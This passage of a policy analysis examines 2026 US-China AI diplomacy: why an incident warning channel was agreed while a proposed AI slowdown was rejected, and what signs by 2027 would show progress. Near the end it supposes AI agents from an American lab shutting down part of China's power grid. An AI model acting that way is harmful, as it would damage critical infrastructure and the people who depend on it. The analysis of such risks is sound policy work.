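Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. In six months the two governments went from no official contact on AI to a dialogue, a planned warning line and an understanding about military decisions. But they announced the dialogue twice, in May and September. The Moscow-Washington hotline opened ten weeks after the US and Soviet governments agreed to it, whereas the AI channel had been under way for ten weeks by 5 December with no public sign that it was working.

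Some of this slowness is probably ordinary. The presidents also agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which is much less sensitive, but it did not meet until 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why the warning line passed and the slowdown did not

In September Trump faced two requests for action on the danger of AI escaping control. He dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown as part of a hoax, but less than two weeks later he agreed with Xi to set up the incident channel.

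He gave up very little by agreeing to the channel, and no company stood to lose business. ABC News reports that in the week of the summit, OpenAI called for governments and infrastructure operators worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing threats. A slowdown would have cost companies a lot and required cooperation from their rivals and probably Congress.

The channel also had an official, Bessent, in charge of it. Bessent was already meeting He Lifeng about trade, so nobody had to create a new forum. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the channel at the New York talks. No official of his rank was pressing Trump for a slowdown.

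Leaders at a summit also need results they can announce at once. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the channel together as the seventh item, between cooperation against narcotics and the arrival of two pandas at Zoo Atlanta. A promise that two presidents can make on their own authority fits easily into such a list, while a slowdown would have raised awkward questions about enforcement.

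Finally, the administration could present the channel as something a strong country offers, which is much harder to do with a slowdown. Bessent has said that talks are possible because the United States leads, and after Shenzhen he said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

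All of these reasons favoured the channel and counted against the slowdown, so we can't tell from the comparison which one was decisive. Abiri's idea would be a better test, because rules on what developers do before release would burden companies without giving up the American lead. If Trump accepted such rules with Xi, the burden on companies was probably not the decisive reason against the slowdown. He seems unlikely to accept them, because he rejected Hassabis's testing body that same month and probably wouldn't promise Beijing something he refused at home.

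Giving the talks to the Treasury helped get them started but may also make them easier to stop, because they now take place within the trade consultations and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended its climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military ones. If China still sees AI talks as a central part of the wider relationship, it may suspend them in the next crisis, when both sides would most need a warning line.

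The talks have survived one dispute so far. The US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected. Xi still met Trump, and according to the Chinese account cited by CNA, they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations.

### What to look for by the end of 2027

| | Small steps are leading further | They have stalled |
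|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both sides name technical offices and define an incident in writing | It is still something they have "agreed to establish" |
| Warnings | One side reports a failure that the other had not noticed | Each learns of the other's failures from the press |
| Company reporting | Both countries require it by law | American companies can still choose |
| Military decisions | A written rule lists what a human must approve | The presidents repeat the spoken promise |
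| Political disputes | The dialogue continues through a serious quarrel | One side suspends it |
| Burden on companies | Both governments require testing before release | They agree only to more meetings |

McGuire could accept a working channel and still be right that nothing larger will follow. Required testing in both countries would be much stronger evidence against him, especially if it resulted from the dialogue. A written military rule would also be strong evidence, since armed forces would have to change how they operate.

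Some of these signs may be hard to see, because governments might keep a successful warning secret. A lack of news about the channel is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses it. But suspending the talks would become public almost immediately, as Beijing's decisions in 2022 did.

A serious accident would make it harder to tell whether small agreements had led to a larger one. If AI agents from an American lab shut down part of China's power grid in 2027 and the two countries then agreed to limits, the accident might fully explain the agreement. The best evidence that the earlier steps had helped would be signs that negotiators had built on them, such as using definitions from the dialogue or choosing inspectors from the offices that ran the channel. If the negotiators used none of the earlier work, the small agreements probably contributed little.
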